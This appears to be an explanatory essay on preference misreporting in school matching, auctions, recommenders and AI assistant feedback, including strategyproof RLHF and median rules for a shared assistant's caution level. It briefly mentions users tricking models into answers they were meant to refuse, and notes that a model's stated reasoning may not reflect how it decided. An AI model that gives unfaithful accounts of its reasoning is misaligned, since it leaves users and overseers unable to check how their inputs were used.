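Users of an assistant such as ChatGPT can rate an answer thumbs up or down, or reply that it was wrong. In some products they can also edit the information the assistant has stored about them, or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to that information. Feedback can improve the current conversation, and developers can also use it to train later models.

Most conversations with AI assistants contain little explicit feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations. About 4% contained written feedback, which was often as vague as "wrong". They also interviewed 16 users. The 11 experienced users mostly repeated or reworded a request, started a new chat, or fixed the answer themselves. Four of the five inexperienced users said they hadn't known they could give feedback.

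Much of the feedback users give is indirect. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a label on the y-axis of a chart, which implies that the first chart wasn't good enough. Such replies are a noisy guide for training a model, as the paper's full title notes. Some users respond approvingly when they have tricked a model into giving an answer it was supposed to refuse.

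AI assistants with memory save users' preferences from ordinary conversation. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from the exported data of 80 ChatGPT users. In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no detectable request to remember anything. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, also says in its documentation that the assistant may save useful details without being asked. Most of these users were therefore providing information for later answers without intending to.

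OpenAI also says that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. Yet Dash and colleagues estimate that 35% of the participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories. That estimate relies on labels from another AI model, which matched human annotators' labels about 74% of the time.

People can shape what an assistant stores only if they know it stores something. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, found that 15 of 20 participants knew ChatGPT could carry information from one chat to another, and 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. After looking at their stored memories, some said they might be more selective about what they shared.

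In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that some people already shape what they tell AI assistants. They interviewed 18 users in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some left out personal details or removed names before pasting in a text. One began again in a "completely new environment" because the assistant kept revising code to fit an outdated request. Others misunderstood the memory in ways that could defeat such precautions. Several believed that it lasts only as long as a chat, and someone who believes this may start a new chat expecting the old details to be gone when they are still stored.

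These users were mainly protecting their privacy. Only the programmer who started again was clearly trying to get better answers, and starting again isn't a false report. So the interviews show that people edit what they tell assistants, but they don't show that people misstate their preferences to steer the assistants' answers.

There is even less evidence about ratings. The data that ChatGPT users can export include a list of the answers they rated, but Dash and colleagues analysed only the conversations. None of the studies of assistants described here measured how often people click thumbs up or thumbs down, or how often they choose between two answers shown side by side. The studies also didn't test whether people misreport their opinion of an answer to influence later ones.

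In theory, users have more reason to manage what an assistant remembers about them than to give false ratings, unless they believe that ratings also change the answers they get. This is an inference and not a finding. A stored memory can affect a user's next conversation, but if a company pools a thumbs-down with millions of others to train a future model, the rating will hardly affect the person who gave it, just as one family's list hardly affects which schools a district expands.

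### When a platform takes behaviour at face value

Suppose a music service changes its help page to say that likes matter more than listening time. Users start giving more likes, as they did in Cen and colleagues' experiment, though nothing else has changed. An analyst who didn't know about the help page might conclude that people had begun to enjoy the music more.

The same error can spoil a comparison of two algorithms. Cen and colleagues point out that people might click "like" more often under a new algorithm because its suggestions are worse and they are trying to correct it. A company that treats likes as a measure of satisfaction would then adopt the worse algorithm. Behaviour under one algorithm may not predict behaviour under another, because users adapt to the algorithm they think they are using.

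A single piece of feedback can understate or overstate what a user likes. Skipping the cat video looks like disliking cats, and giving Blink-182 a thumbs-up looks like liking that song. Recommenders also use one person's behaviour to choose what similar people see, so a false like could get the song recommended to others who hate it. Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Haupt and co-authors in which users exaggerate how their tastes differ from other groups' so that the system can tell them apart, which affects minorities in particular.

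Economists face a similar problem when applicants leave schools they can't get into off their lists, but economists can correct for some of it because they know the assignment rule and the admission cutoffs. A platform knows its own algorithm but not what each user believes about it. If one user thinks the algorithm counts likes and another thinks it counts listening time, they may respond differently to a song they enjoy equally.

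Discouraging users from strategizing wouldn't necessarily help. If the user in the example watches every cat video she enjoys, and the algorithm does respond by making eight of her next ten videos about cats, her feed gets worse. By skipping a cat video she would have enjoyed, she misreported her opinion of that video but got a better selection overall.

With assistants, the larger risk may be that developers read too much into silence. One of Sharma and colleagues' participants accepts a poor answer and fixes it by hand because that is quicker than explaining what was wrong. If the developer counts the end of that conversation as a success, the model's training data will include a poor answer labeled as a good one.

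## Would an AI agent report more accurately on a person's behalf?

One proposal is to have a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) ask a person about schools, courses or goods, infer her preferences from the answers, and submit a report for her. Computer scientists call such a program a proxy. If the rule is strategyproof, Ana only has to say what she likes, without having to find out why an honest list is safe.

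The proxy has to learn her preferences and then submit them unaltered. An ordinary program could do the second step by copying a ranking into a form, but a general-purpose assistant that reads the rules and chooses what to submit could make the same mistakes as a person.

### Do language models report honestly?

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested late-2025 versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.2's extended reasoning switched off. Five applicants competed for five places, and the model chose each applicant's list separately. The prompt gave it the applicant's true ranking, everyone else's preferences and the matching rule.

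Under serial dictatorship with a random order, 99% to 100% of the models' lists were honest. For DA, the researchers reused the instructions from Cerrone and co-authors' experiment with people. In two markets from that experiment, the models were honest 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. The models often misreported under immediate acceptance, where doing so usually got them a better place, so they weren't just copying the ranking in the prompt.

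Cerrone and co-authors had also tested a rule that adjusts the DA result, like one of the rules the Colchester parents faced. It isn't strategyproof, yet about 70% of people reported honestly under it, more than under DA. The models reported honestly 87% of the time under this rule, less often than under DA, as the theory would suggest. But the models' misreports often left them worse off.

Other results fit the theory less well. Gemini's rate of honest reporting was mostly between 70% and 90% under TTC, which is strategyproof, and higher under the rule that isn't strategyproof. GPT-5.2 misreported more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the preferences and rules were the same. In some explanations, the models also named the rule or its dominant strategy, which the prompt had not mentioned, so they may have relied on textbook accounts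 of DA in their training data. A reversed rule like Guillen and Veszteg's would be a good test of whether the models can work out the best strategy from the instructions.

Older models made clearer mistakes. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) studied four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They were chosen because they still made enough errors for changes in wording or format to matter. In sealed-bid second-price auctions for prizes worth up to $49, all four bid too little on average, whereas people usually bid too much. The average underbid ranged from $0.50 for Claude to $5.30 for Gemma.

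The most common plan was to bid just below the prize's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to underbid about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid (66%, 68% and 60% of plans). According to one theory, people make a similar mistake by treating deferred acceptance as if it were immediate acceptance.

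A clock auction helped the models, as it helps people. The average underbid across the four models fell from 2.67 dollars to about 0.50, even though they weren't shown when rivals dropped out. Seeing this is part of what helps people.

For DA, Zhu and colleagues found that the models put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Each list of four schools contains six pairs, and a misreported list has at least one pair in the wrong order, so at most about a quarter of the lists were misreports. The researchers then added different pieces of text to the prompt.

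| Text added to the DA prompt | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| A rejection only sends you to your next choice | 0.2% |
| The possible outcomes, set out branch by branch | 1.7% |
| Think one step ahead | 7.8% |
| Think two steps ahead | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others will do | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others expect you to do | 9.1% |

Explaining to the models why honesty is safe nearly eliminated their errors, whereas in an experiment by Gonczarowski and colleagues, better explanations of DA hardly changed what people did. Asking the models to think about others made them do worse, although asking people to predict another player's move has sometimes helped. Zhu and colleagues also tried an OSP version of DA with yes-or-no questions. The models answered wrongly between 0% and 8% of the time, but this measure isn't comparable with wrongly ordered pairs, so it doesn't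 show whether the questions helped.

These results go out of date quickly. Four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid within about 3 cents of the prize's value on average. But when the prompt described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to 8.70 dollars. In many of its plans, it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best bid for that format. GPT-5 still bid correctly. A model that reports honestly under one description of a rule may therefore not do so under another.

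### Can a proxy learn what someone wants?

In all these tests, the prompt contained the true preferences. An agent acting for a real person has to discover them, which is hardest when there are too many possible outcomes to rank, as with course schedules at Wharton.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds one step to the Wharton form. After giving points to courses, a student writes a paragraph about what she wants, such as a free day or at least one of two overlapping courses. A language model reads the paragraph and chooses, on her behalf, which schedule she would prefer in each of about 300 pairs. Another program uses these choices to correct the preferences inferred from her form.

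The proxy answered about 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When it wasn't required to go through the courses in each schedule first, it answered only 60% correctly. The 72% version gave students schedules worth 19% more to them, on average, than the form alone would have. The gain was 14% with an earlier system that asked students themselves 20 such questions. However, about a quarter of students got a worse schedule with the proxy.

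Soumalias and colleagues also replaced the language model with a program that made mistakes at random, to see how accurate a proxy needs to be.

| Correct answers | Change in the schedule's value | Students better off |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −14% | 26% |
| 60% | +4% | 53% |
| 65% | +18% | 72% |
| 70% | +26.5% | 84.5% |

A proxy can therefore do harm even if it is right more often than not. The random program also gained more at 70% accuracy than the language model did at 72%, possibly because random mistakes tend to cancel out over 300 questions, while a language model's mistakes may all be in the same direction. If a student forgets to mention that she can't come in on Fridays, the proxy may keep choosing schedules with Friday classes no matter how many questions it answers, and only asking the student another question would help.

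Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, studied proxies that repeatedly question the bidder. Bidders wanted combinations of six items, so there were 64 possible bundles. An older kind of proxy asks what particular bundles are worth, or whether the bidder would prefer a different bundle at the current prices. This older proxy needed about ten exchanges per bidder to reach an allocation worth 75% of the best possible total.

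Letting a language model choose the questions didn't speed this up. When the model also guessed the value of bundles it hadn't asked about, four exchanges were enough, and when it began with one open-ended question, two were enough. The guesses helped approximate a bidder's values quickly, but the older method needed about ten fewer exchanges than a combined version to learn those values exactly.

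Both teams simulated the people as well as the proxies. Soumalias and colleagues had a language model turn each student's numerical preferences into a paragraph, and they gave every course unlimited places. When the simulated students made about half as many mistakes on the form, the gain fell from 19% to 4%, and the 4% gain could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both proxies and bidders, which may have made the bidders unusually easy for the proxies to understand. The simulated people also had settled preferences from the start, which real people may not have.

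### Which mistakes would a proxy remove?

A proxy can ask Ana questions that don't require her to understand DA, such as "If X and Y both offered you a place, which would you take?" When Chen, Katuščák and colleagues reduced matching to a choice of this kind, nearly everyone answered honestly. But an ordinary questionnaire could include the same questions, and five schools would require at most ten comparisons. The case for a language model is stronger when there are millions of schedules to compare.

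With a short list of schools, a proxy that infers Ana's preferences could introduce errors that she wouldn't make herself, and those errors might do her more harm than her own. People's own misreports are often harmless because they involve schools that are out of reach, but a proxy that misreads a remark about bus journeys could just as easily swap two schools that would both take her. A proxy could therefore misreport less often than people do and still get them worse places.

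It also can't tell Ana whether a school she has never visited would suit her. At best, it can suggest which schools to visit. If she forms her preferences as she answers, the order of the questions may affect the result. And if she dreads rejection, a proxy that asks only where she would rather study won't learn that she would rather not apply to X.

### Whom would she have to trust?

A parent who suspects that the system will penalize a long list would have to trust the proxy as well. The proxy may also hold information that the form doesn't require. For example, a seller who runs a bidder's proxy in an ascending auction could learn the price at which the bidder plans to quit, and use fake bids to push the price to just below that point.

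A company that supplies proxies to several participants could also coordinate their reports. Strategyproofness ensures only that no participant gains by misreporting alone, so a group may still gain by misreporting together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy value an object at 100, 60 and 20 dollars in a second-price auction. If one company represents both Ana and Ben, it can withhold Ben's bid, which would have lost anyway, so that Ana pays 20 dollars instead of 60.

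If Ana sees her list before the proxy submits it, she can catch errors, but she might also move a safe school to the top, which is the mistake the proxy was supposed to prevent. Asking her to confirm the comparisons the list is based on might be better.

Asking the proxy to explain itself is a weaker check. When Zhu and colleagues told their four older models why honest bidding is safe, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, although the evidence for this drop is borderline after correcting for the 20 prompts they compared. None of the 600 plans the models wrote after this explanation repeated the argument. Another prompt got the models to write much more about worst cases without improving their bids.

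### Would she tell the proxy the truth?

If the proxy passes on exactly what Ana says and the rule is strategyproof, telling it the truth is a dominant strategy, because telling it something false has the same effect as submitting a false list herself. But she can still make the same mistake as before. If she believes that asking for X will hurt her chances at Y, she may tell the proxy that Y is her favourite, and it will submit that misreport. Unlike a form, however, the proxy can ask why she wants Y first if she has just praised X at length.

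If she doubts only her own ability to strategize, she has good reason to be honest with the proxy and let it choose a strategy. That could help her most under immediate acceptance, where Hoshino and colleagues found that models often misreport successfully. But families with good proxies would then do better and those without would do worse, the kind of inequality Boston wanted to end. If she instead distrusts the school district, and the district runs the proxy, she has no more reason to tell the proxy the truth than to write it on the form. She may leave things out, as some ChatGPT users already do.

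Huang and colleagues assume that bidders are truthful with their proxies. In their auction, a winner may have to pay as much as her proxy says the bundle is worth to her, so she has a reason to understate its value. They suggest that open-ended conversation makes it hard even to define a profitable misreport, which may discourage people from trying. But many people misreport under DA, where no misreport is profitable.

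## What follows for interfaces that ask AI users for feedback and values?

Many people misreport even when honesty is safe, so a developer might want to reassure users that they can say what they think. That reassurance would be false if users could gain by exaggerating. The administrators of the old medical match made this mistake when they told students that honesty was safe under a rule that didn't make it safe.

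For many ways of training AI assistants, it would be false to promise users that honesty is their best strategy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies, the developer fits a scoring formula to their choices, and the model learns to produce replies that score well. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two recent versions of RLHF designed for people with differing tastes are not strategyproof, meaning that a person can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. In their example, one person who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care a lot about a feature of the replies that matters to nobody. This gives her so much influence that, in the worst case, the trained model is almost worthless to the group.

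With k people, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model, measured by average satisfaction. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. If a strategyproof rule has to work for all possible preferences, it must either obey one fixed person or only ever choose between two fixed options. A rule that obeys one member of a group of five may give the group a fifth of the satisfaction it could have had.

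The easiest way to make honesty safe is to give each user a setting for her own assistant. If she gets the setting she asks for, and the company uses her answer for nothing else, she has no reason to misreport what she wants. Users gain a reason to misreport when several of them share an assistant.

### Five users and one setting

Suppose five colleagues share an AI assistant, and each says how cautious it should be, from 0 to 10. Four answer 2, 4, 7 and 9, and the fifth prefers 6. The company could average all five answers, average the middle three, or use the median, which is the middle answer.

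| Her answer | Average | Average without extremes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 6.3 | 7 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7 |

To get a 6, she has to answer 8 if the company averages the answers, and 7 if it averages them after dropping the highest and lowest. If it uses the median, she can answer 6. The other four answers then limit her to a menu of levels from 4 to 7, and she gets the one closest to her answer, so exaggerating to 10 would get her a 7 instead of the 6 she wants.

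*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains why this holds in general. If a user's answer is the median, the result is already her ideal. If her ideal is below the median, she can change the result only by answering above the median, which moves it further from her ideal.

An ordinary explanation of the rule could read:

> Five people each choose a level from 0 to 10. We put the answers in order and set the assistant to the middle one.

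A menu explanation could read:

> The other four people's answers determine a range of levels. Your answer can't change that range. We set the assistant to the level in the range closest to your answer.

The ordinary explanation makes the result easy to check, but users have to work out why exaggerating wouldn't help. The menu explanation makes this much clearer, but it doesn't show how five people with different ranges end up with the same level. When the answers are 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, the person who answered 2 has a range from 6 to 7 and the person who answered 9 has a range from 4 to 6, yet both get 6. The two explanations are short enough to show together, unlike the two descriptions of DA. In a small laboratory vote, people were honest somewhat more often after a menu description than after an ordinary one, but no one has tested whether AI users would respond the same way.

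An interface should not promise in either explanation that honesty is safe unless users have what economists call single-peaked preferences, meaning that each user likes results less the further they are from her ideal in either direction. Suppose the fifth user likes level 10 best but prefers 4 to 7, because she finds a moderately cautious assistant hard to predict. If she honestly answers 10, she gets 7, so she would do better to answer 4. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out that real voters may not have single-peaked preferences. An interface could warn users that honesty may not be safe for them if they prefer either extreme to something in between.

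*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) reports the experiment closest to this example, which tested all three rules on 135 students in Cyprus. Groups of five voted on a number from 1 to 100, and each student lost a point for every unit between the result and her assigned ideal. Under the average, most votes were at either end of the scale. Dropping the highest and lowest votes before averaging didn't stop this. Under the median, votes were less extreme, and the result was on average only 2.3 points from the middle student's ideal. But the students could watch everyone's votes and the resulting payoffs change while they decided, so they might have done worse without that preview.

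### Several settings at once

The median is less reliable when settings depend on each other. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) asked groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three projects. A company might similarly ask users to divide 100 points among caution, brevity and warmth. The three medians may not add up to 100, so the rule scales them up or down, and people can sometimes gain by misreporting. One participant wanted 20, 20 and 60. If everyone were honest, she would get 12.5, 12.5 and 75, but by asking for 35, 35 and 30 she could get exactly what she wanted. None of the participants in her position found this misreport.

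Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to RLHF one feature at a time, assuming that the features can vary independently. Because their method estimates people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons, it is only approximately strategyproof. If a person's comparisons cover the possible replies well, the most she can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes. Four times as many comparisons would roughly halve the possible gain. A developer using this method could tell users only that they have little, rather than nothing, to gain by misreporting.

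### Showing what an answer can change

Even with a suitable rule, the interface's design could affect how accurately people answer. The table shows where researchers have tested six design choices, or similar ones, as ways to get better reports.

| Design choice | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Showing what an answer can change | Matching, auctions and small votes |
| Asking in steps | Matching and auctions |
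| Flagging contradictory answers | Matching, mostly through related warnings |
| Letting users check how an answer was used | Matching |
| Allowing "I don't know" | Untested |
| Separating feedback on a reply from values | Untested |

The 2025 and 2026 studies of AI interfaces described here touch on some of these choices, but they don't show that any choice makes users report their preferences more accurately.

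People who read a bare menu description of DA understood strategyproofness better than those who read a textbook definition, which is the best support for showing users what their answer can change. Zhang also recommends pointing out the effect of a small change. An interface that sets the level at the median answer could tell the fifth user that raising her answer from 6 to 7 will either leave the level unchanged or raise it from 6 to 7. If her ideal is 6, she can see that neither result would help her. Zhang's evidence comes from auctions and matching, so applying it to AI feedback is an inference.

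Showing her the actual range could make her answer less accurate, and it would reveal two of her colleagues' answers. If someone whose ideal is 9 sees that her range is 4 to 7, she knows every answer from 7 to 10 will give the same result, so she has little reason to state her ideal accurately. An interface can avoid both problems by explaining that a range exists without giving its limits. In a group of thousands, the range would usually be so narrow that one answer could hardly change anything, and users should know that too.

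### Asking in steps

Clock auctions and admissions in rounds suggest that people may do better if they make one small decision at a time. But *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that asking in steps can't make honesty obviously best under the median when there are three or more voters. If one of five users wants level 6 and honestly says so, the result is still 0 when everyone else names 0. If she answers 10 instead, the result could be exactly 6, depending on the others' answers, so the worst result of honesty is worse than the best result of exaggerating.

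An obviously strategyproof alternative is to start the level at 10 and lower it until somebody says stop. Each user can safely wait until the level reaches her ideal. But the most cautious person always decides, so in the example the assistant would end up at level 9.

An assistant can also ask about values in conversation, with follow-up questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested a health assistant that asks questions before it answers. In the largest of its four studies, 130 people took part in a randomized comparison of this assistant with an ordinary one. The study examined which assistant people preferred and how the conversations differed. These outcomes don't show whether people described their preferences accurately.

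A conversation may also change the answers it is meant to collect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed AI-generated response to it. Both groups then wrote advice and answered a questionnaire about their values. According to the paper's full title, the conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities toward "personal focus". A company that asks about values right after a chat might therefore mistake a passing shift for a lasting preference. Asking again a few days later would help detect this.

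### Contradictions and checks

Suppose a user gives 6 as her ideal level but later says she would rather have 9 than 7. An interface could show her both answers and ask whether she wants to change either. She may have made a mistake, or her preferences may not be single-peaked, in which case the guarantee that honesty is the best strategy doesn't apply to her. In admissions, warning applicants that their lists are risky has led some to improve their lists.

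A warning may pressure people to be consistent when they have good reasons not to be. For example, someone might want high caution for medical questions and low caution for fiction. In the Wharton experiment, some students also changed their minds when asked about the same two schedules again. A warning should therefore let users keep both answers and shouldn't suggest which one to change.

*AI and My Values* (2026) tried something similar with values that a model had inferred from people's chats. Participants could read the model's reasoning and compare its answers to 57 questionnaire items with their own. Where the answers differed, interviewers asked whether the model had misunderstood them or noticed something they had missed. The interviews show one way to discuss contradictions, but they don't establish which answer was right.

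Zhu and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, so reading a model's reasoning is also a weak way for people to check how it used their answers.

If the company uses the median, it could publish all five answers without names, so that each user could find her own and confirm which one is the middle. Publishing cutoffs serves a similar purpose in school admissions, and Hakimov and Raghavan's laboratory results support the practice. But a user who verifies that the level is 6 still can't tell whether the assistant behaves as a level-6 assistant should. She would also need to see how it responds to the same requests at different levels.

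Telling users how a system uses their answers can also change what they report, as Cen and colleagues found with likes in their music player. Users would still have no reason to misreport under a strategyproof rule, but under another rule they could use the information to exaggerate more effectively.

### Uncertain users and ambiguous thumbs

Some users may not know what level of caution they want. If the form makes them choose a number, the company may mistake a guess for a preference. It makes a similar mistake if a slider starts at 5 and it counts an untouched slider as an answer. In the example, an untouched slider would make the result 5, a level that nobody chose.

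An "I don't know" button avoids this, but the rule has to handle missing answers properly. If the fifth user presses it, the remaining answers are 2, 4, 7 and 9. Averaging the middle two gives 5.5, but then the person whose ideal is 4 could answer 0 and bring the result down to 4.5. If the company always uses the lower of the two middle answers, honesty is still the best strategy, and pressing the button never gets a user a better result than stating her ideal. The main objection is that people who are merely busy may press it too, leaving the decision to those with the strongest views. Offering to show examples of replies at different levels might help people who are really unsure.

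Feedback on a single reply creates a different kind of uncertainty, because the company may not know what the user meant. A user who gives a thumbs-down to a reply that refuses to discuss a drug dose may think that this refusal was wrong, or that the assistant is too cautious in general. Asking separately about the reply and about her general preferences would let her say which. The evidence for this is indirect. For example, one music listener "liked" a song they hated in order to hear more punk.

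Asking users separately whether a reply was helpful and how they want the assistant to behave takes more effort, and most users already give little explicit feedback. Separate questions also don't encourage honesty if the company combines the answers afterwards. A user who wants a less cautious assistant would still have reason to give a thumbs-down to cautious replies that she found helpful. The company would have to keep the two kinds of answers separate in training too.

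### How to test such an interface

A test of the caution setting could begin by measuring what people understand. Gonczarowski and colleagues used 13 abstract questions and 5 about what to do in practice, and the practical ones predicted honest play much better. An abstract question about the median might be, "You answered 6 and the result was 4. Could you have got 7 by answering 10?" (No, because a result of 4 means your range ended there.) A practical one might ask whether it sometimes pays to answer higher than one's ideal. Some participants should get almost no explanation, because the others' scores mean little without a baseline. The test should also use the interface's intended users, because Cornell students understood more than people recruited online.

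Researchers could then induce preferences by giving each participant an ideal level and paying her 10 dollars minus 1 dollar for every point between that level and the result. But she may copy the number she was given. To detect this, the researchers could randomly assign some groups to use the average instead of the median, explain the rule accurately, and tell each participant the other four answers. In the example, someone who understands the rules would answer 6 under the median and 8 under the average. If an interface gets people to answer 6 under both, it has probably not taught them how the rules differ.

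If the interface asks its questions in steps, researchers need to score every step. Zhu and colleagues' sequential version of DA sometimes revealed so little of a model's ranking that the usual measure recorded no errors, even though the model had answered some questions wrongly.

Researchers can find out which misreports matter by replacing each one with the participant's ideal and recalculating the result. In Puppe and Rollmann's budget experiment, only 19% of votes under the median-based rule were honest, but 60% were best responses to honest votes from everyone else. When participants knew each other's ideals, those who could decide the result were honest 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest. Researchers should repeat the recalculation with many different sets of other people's answers, because a misreport that is harmless in one group may be harmful in another. If the company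 also wants to know what users prefer, it should measure how far their answers are from their ideals.

Laboratory rates of misreporting may not carry over to real users. *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022) reports much less strategic behaviour in a field experiment on dividing a budget between two public projects than laboratory data suggest. A trial with real users could compare their stated ideals with their choices between actual replies, although neither is certain to reveal their true preferences.

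Trust is best measured by what people do as well as what they say. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants answered a questionnaire about their values and read three AI advisors' replies to eight dilemmas. They later chose which advisor, if any, to use for new tasks. A study of the caution setting could let users decide whether to state their ideal or leave the question blank. More trust isn't always better, because users have a reason to be wary of stating their ideal when the setting is the average of everyone's answers. An interface that explains the rules well should make these users less willing to state their ideal than users whose setting is the median.
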